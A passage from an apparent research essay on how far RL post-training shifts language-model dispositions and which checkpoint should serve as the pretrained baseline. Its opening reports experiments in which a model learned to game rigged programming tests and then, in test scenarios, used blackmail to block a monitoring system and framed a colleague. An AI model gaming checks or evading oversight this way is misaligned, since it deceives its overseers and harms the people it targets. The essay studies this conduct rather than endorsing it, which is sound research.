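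1. They started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training.
2. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail.
3. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran.
4. They trained the model with GRPO for 24 steps, with four problems in each.

By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also behaved worse in situations unrelated to programming. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for a financial violation to gain more influence. An automated auditor looked for deception and cooperation with misuse in 101 further scenarios. Misalignment rose as cheating became common, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

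When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour, it still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. The training problems and the reward were the same, but a sentence or two of context determined whether cheating led to broader misalignment. Neither the number of training steps nor the reward curve would have shown this difference.

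This supports the earlier point that a few bits can matter a lot if they bear on a model's goals. The run was short, and the updates that mattered came mostly while the model was learning to cheat, before all its answers passed. But a short run can still make a large update. The learning rate was 200 times the one Runwal and colleagues used for RL, although the two are not directly comparable because this one applied to a LoRA adapter. To show that a small change in weights is enough, someone would have to measure how far the weights moved as well as how the model behaved.

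Other attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models at the UK AI Security Institute. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that these models reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. Its own result, judging by its title, was similar. RL can evidently shift dispositions well beyond the training task, but learning to cheat does not always cause such a shift. It is still unclear what determines whether cheating leads to broader misalignment, because the models, tasks and starting checkpoints all differ between studies.

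Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the effect by adding a training stage before RL. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents, mixed with ordinary pretraining text, that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged. After RL, however, it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the overall misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for theirs.

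The researchers suspect that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents strengthened the link they were supposed to break. When they used documents to create a new link, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, RL moved the model toward that kind of reasoning, as intended. Neither the documents nor RL alone had much effect on the model's moral reasoning, but the two together changed it, so adding up the effects of each stage measured alone would have missed the change.

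## Which checkpoint should count as the pretrained prior

The small-update argument assumes that a model gets its dispositions from human text before RL begins. Researchers usually test this by comparing the finished model with the base model that its developer released. Most base models have not themselves been trained with RL, but their training data may include a good deal of text generated by RL-trained models. In that case, the comparison leaves out part of RL's influence.

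### Text by RL-trained models in base models

DeepSeek-V3-Base is a mild case. In a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it pretrained the model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned from them. DeepSeek gives no figure, but even 0.03% of the model's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens would be about 4.4 billion, slightly more than R1's main SFT set. Those tokens probably had less effect scattered through pretraining than the same number would have had in a late SFT round.

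DeepSeek also thinks V3-Base saw many reasoning traces, because its corpus contains so much mathematics and code. Many of these traces could be worked solutions written by people, but either way, DeepSeek credits them with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions that RL could reinforce. R1-Zero, the best-known example of reasoning learned through RL alone, therefore started from a model that could already produce some plausible solutions.

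The Allen Institute added model-written text to Olmo 3 Base deliberately, during mid-training, and published the list in *Olmo 3*. These are some of the sources:

| Data in the 100-billion-token mix | Tokens | Where the text came from |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reasoning traces | 6.5 billion | QwQ, Gemini and public collections such as OpenThoughts2 |
| New reasoning traces | 1.0 billion | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
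| Edited mathematical reasoning | 0.85 billion | An existing dataset, revised by GPT-4.1 |
| Rewritten mathematics pages | 7.4 billion | Web pages, rewritten by Qwen3 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 5.9 billion | Reddit threads, rewritten by GPT-4o mini |

The first three rows total about 8.3 billion tokens, which is 8% of the mid-training mix but only about 0.14% of all the tokens the base model was trained on. The Allen Institute labels nearly 58% of the mix as synthetic. QwQ and o4-mini, both reasoning models trained with RL, generated some of the traces.

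When the Allen Institute removed the reasoning traces and instruction data from the mix, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the base model's mathematics score was 43.1 instead of 48.7. In another test, it ran RL on two early base models. The one trained on too little reasoning data did not learn to backtrack or check its answers, and its responses did not grow longer. In this case, these behaviors, which people often credit to RL, depended on the mid-training data.

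### Benchmark problems in Qwen's base models

Many studies of RL, including the token-swapping experiments described earlier, start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba has not published these models' training data, and a strange result made researchers suspicious of it. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, the set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards.

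Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had memorised the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they showed several models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the question word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
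| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests came out after the Qwen models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the problems without seeing the end of each one. The researchers then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

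Memorisation can also distort measurements of drift. Wu and colleagues found that the KL divergence per token between the model before and after RL was much lower on MATH-500 than on new arithmetic problems. A study that measures KL on problems the base model has memorised can therefore underestimate how much RL changes the model's responses to new ones.

The wrong prompt format can make RL look more effective than it is. Qwen's base models scored far worse on questions wrapped in Alibaba's chat template. Much of the apparent gain from RL came from adapting the models to that template, which brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly to the score it could already reach without one.

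Outsiders can assume little about a base model when they can't inspect its data. Qwen's base models could have learned benchmark problems and their solutions from the web, where both are widespread, so this evidence doesn't show that they learned from RL-trained models.

Olmo 3 allows a cleaner test. The Allen Institute searched its mid-training data for benchmark questions and found complete validation and test sets inside existing datasets. It removed the matches, then filtered the RL questions against the pretraining and mid-training data. As a check, it ran RL on the base model with random rewards, and the model did not improve. Correct rewards raised the model's scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, including the share of problems it solved within 32 attempts. Memorised answers therefore probably don't explain those gains.

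### The same RL from different starting points

Random rewards can help even when the test problems have not leaked into the training data. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran RL on checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo 2 7B, using newly generated arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards had much effect. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. After only five billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

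Four lucky runs out of eight account for most of that last average. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from five billion tokens into mid-training, on identical saved answers with identical random rewards. They used two sets of answers, with 16 runs for each checkpoint on each set. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on one set and 4.5 on the other, while the earlier one gained 2.9 and 0.6. Since the data and rewards were the same, the difference must lie in the models. Mid-training had made the model much more responsive after adding only about 0.13% to the tokens it had seen.

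Mao and colleagues think the later checkpoint already had abilities it did not fully use, and that random rewards sometimes reinforced them by chance. This is good evidence for part of the small-update argument, since a reward with no information about right answers cannot have taught the model arithmetic. But random rewards produced large gains only after mid-training had begun, and only in some runs, so the result suggests that RL stays close to the mid-trained model but is weaker evidence that it stays close to the model from before mid-training.

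The clearest demonstration comes from models whose entire training the researchers controlled. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then ran GRPO on problems of various difficulties and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

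- **On problems within the pretraining range,** RL made the models more likely to succeed at the first attempt. It did not increase the number of problems they could solve within 128 attempts.
- **On slightly harder problems (11 to 14 operations),** which the base model occasionally solved, RL added new abilities. The share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose by up to 42 points, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations.
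- **When RL used only the hardest problems (17 to 20 operations),** the models almost never succeeded and learned little.

RL therefore added abilities only where pretraining coverage was lacking and the problems were at the edge of what the model could already do. This may explain why Yue and colleagues found that RL mostly made existing solutions more likely, while NVIDIA's researchers found tasks that a model could solve only after RL. Pretraining data includes many standard mathematics problems but few unusual puzzles.

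A small amount of pretraining data can determine whether RL works. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the problems a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. If 0.1% or less of the pretraining data used the new setting, RL failed to extend the model's skills to it. With 1%, RL succeeded even on 20-operation problems, although all the pretraining examples in that setting had taken two operations.

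The researchers also tried mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations before RL. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than RL alone. If a developer did this and released only the mid-trained checkpoint as its base model, outsiders would see that it could already solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, and would probably conclude that RL had only made it more consistent. If they had compared against the earlier checkpoint instead, they would have seen RL teach the model to solve those problems.

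The study used tiny models doing arithmetic and did not test dispositions, but the same thing could plausibly happen with a disposition. If reasoning traces in mid-training had already taught a model to keep trying until something passes the tests, RL would add little, and someone measuring from the base model would find only a small change.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what RL adds depends on the base model. In experiments with three small models, some checkpoints could carry out every step of a task but learned nothing from RL, because they never combined the steps into a complete solution. Training on a modest number of worked examples fixed this, and RL then produced large gains. Neither stage would have produced these gains alone, so dividing the credit between them makes little sense.

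The common finding that RL narrows a model's range of solutions depends on where RL begins. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and ran RL on its checkpoints. RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint increased the share of school mathematics problems the model solved within 32 attempts, but RL after SFT reduced that share. RL began to help after only four billion tokens of pretraining, though some runs at that stage failed. However, they pretrained on OLMo 2's mid-training mix, which was 20% mathematics, so their model never had a checkpoint from before mid-training in the usual sense.

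RL can begin too early to be useful. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that chess models with too little pretraining gained little from RL. It also found that the best split of compute between pretraining and RL shifts toward RL as the total budget grows. If the same holds for language models, developers will have reason to keep increasing RL's share.

### Training with no clear end to pretraining

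Some researchers have started using rewards during pretraining itself. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, describe a method developed at Meta:

1. The software cuts a document into chunks of 128 tokens. At each step, the model in training sees the text so far.
2. An existing post-trained model rewrites the next chunk, for example to make it safer.
3. The model in training writes several continuations of its own.
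4. A post-trained judge scores the original chunk, the rewrite and the model's continuations.
5. The update makes the best-scoring version more likely and, in one variant, the worst-scoring version less likely.

When the researchers used this method to continue pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, factuality improved by 36.2% and safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary pretraining. They also trained a model this way from scratch, and safety improved by 14.4%. The only checkpoint of that model from before its first reward is its random starting weights.

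If Tan and colleagues are right, rewards can give a model better habits early in training, so a larger role for RL need not make a model less safe. But anyone arguing that such a model is safe would have to defend the judge and its rewards, because the model's good behaviour would no longer come only from human text.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, remove the boundary between stages altogether. They train the model with one loss from start to finish:

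$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_t}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad q_t=\sum_s \lambda_{s,t}\,q_{s,t}$$

Here $q_{s,t}$ is the text from source *s* at step *t*, and $\lambda_{s,t}$ is that source's share of the training data. The sources can include web text, example responses and the model's own successful answers. Ordinary staged training is the special case where one source at a time has a share of 100%.

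RL fits into this scheme because some RL methods amount to training a model to imitate its own successful answers. In the version the researchers mainly use, if 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 4 and each wrong one gets 0. This trains the model toward the closest perfect policy described earlier.

Song and colleagues ran controlled experiments on a 124-million-parameter model. They introduced mid-training data toward the end of pretraining and kept using it throughout RL. In one run, they also continued training on ordinary pretraining text during RL. For the same total compute, mixing the sources gave higher accuracy than training in stages.

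If large developers adopted this approach, they could still save checkpoints, but calling any one of them the base model would be arbitrary. The information argument would also need restating, because it relies on a clear division between imitation and RL. Under a single loss, the two differ only in who wrote the text and whether a checker selected it.

### Five candidates for the starting point

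Where the stages are still separate, there are five plausible starting points for measuring change.

| Starting point | Question it answers | What it hides | Can outsiders obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before mid-training | How much have mid-training and all later stages changed the model? | Model-written text in the pretraining data | For OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, yes; for most models, no |
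| Released base model | How much has the developer's post-training changed the model? | Mid-training, including any traces from RL-trained models | Often for open models; almost never for closed ones |
| Cold-start model | What did RL add once the model could reason in the wanted form? | Everything learned from the traces, including their authors' RL | Sometimes; Olmo 3's SFT checkpoints are public, R1's Dev1 is not |
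| Latest reference policy | Has the model moved too far since the last reset? | All earlier training, including earlier parts of the same run | Rarely, unless it is also a released checkpoint |
| Counterfactual model, trained without RL-derived data | What difference has RL made, directly or through other models' text? | Nothing in principle, but the answer depends on what replaces the missing data | No; someone would have to train it |

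Several models fit this table badly. R1's weights do not descend from Dev1, its cold-start model, so measuring R1 from Dev1 compares two models on separate branches of training. The "base model" in the ProRL experiments had already been trained on R1's traces, so it is a kind of cold-start model. Recipes without a KL penalty may have no reference policy. If DeepSeek-V4's own weights never went through reward-driven RL, measuring only its own RL would give a change of zero, even though its teachers were trained with RL.

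The counterfactual model also has borderline cases in its training data, such as a web page that a person wrote with a chatbot's help, or a human essay that an RL-trained model selected as high quality. The simplest rule is to exclude text that an RL-trained model wrote or rewrote and keep text that it only selected. But selection also shapes what a model learns, so a careful study would try both this rule and one that excludes selected text.

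### Which one the safety claim needs

The best argument for using the released base model as the prior is that where its dispositions came from doesn't matter. If the base model has good dispositions and post-training changes them very little, the finished model will have good dispositions too, whether the base model learned them from novels or from QwQ. The base model is also already available, so different research groups can measure from the same checkpoint and check one another's results.

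Anthropic's persona account gives another reason not to worry much about model-written text. On this view, a base model learns to imitate many kinds of writers, and AI models are one more kind. It can learn how QwQ reasons without becoming like QwQ, just as it can learn how criminals talk without becoming like them. In Olmo 3's case, the reasoning traces were also only about 0.14% of the data.

The first argument is sound, but it replaces the original claim with a different one. The small-update argument usually infers decent dispositions from the fact that the model learned from people, not from tests showing that a base model is safe. Testing a base model is also hard, because it plays whatever character the prompt suggests. Olmo 3 Base gave real help with 39% of the harmful requests in one of the tests described earlier, but this may only mean that it had not yet learned to act as an assistant.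 Tests also cover only the situations that someone thought of, and the human-text argument is appealing because it would also apply to the rest.

The point about the small share of traces is weaker, because traces come late in training and resemble the finished model's output far more closely than a random web page does. In Olmo 3, traces and instruction data together raised the mathematics score by more than five points. Nobody has reported whether they also changed the model's dispositions.

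The argument for using the counterfactual model is that the safety claim is causal. If RL has contributed little to a model's dispositions, they would be much the same without it, and only a comparison with a model free of RL's influence can test that. Measuring from the released base model leaves out whatever RL contributed through mid-training data, and measuring from a later checkpoint leaves out more.

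The main objection is that there is no single counterfactual model. Deleting the RL-derived text might give different results from replacing it with human text, as happened when Google DeepMind tried to remove Gemini's confusion about dates. A model trained without any reasoning traces would probably also be worse at mathematics, and it would be hard to tell which differences in behaviour came from lower ability. Two pretraining runs can also differ by chance, so one pair of models would not be enough.

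These are good reasons to expect a range of answers from the counterfactual comparison, but they do not make the released base model the right substitute. Assessing whether a finished model keeps the dispositions it learned from human writing requires the counterfactual comparison. The base model is enough to assess a narrower claim, that post-training has not spoiled good behaviour already observed in that base model. This narrower claim is still useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it gives no reason to expect human-like dispositions in untested situations.

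Until someone trains a counterfactual model, the checkpoint before mid-training is the best available approximation for the broader claim. The approximation is closer if the developer collected the pretraining text before late 2022, when chatbot answers began to spread across the web.

Researchers could get closer with Olmo 3. They could start from the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint at the end of pretraining and run mid-training several times with the published mix. They could then repeat those runs, replacing the text from RL-trained models with human-written solutions and explanations matched as closely as possible for subject and difficulty. After giving both groups the same RL, they could compare how often the models cheat, deceive or help with harmful requests. If the two groups behaved alike, the released base model would be a reasonable stand-in for the pretrained prior, at least for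 Olmo 3. The Allen Institute came fairly close to this experiment when it compared mixes with and without traces, but it reported only benchmark scores.
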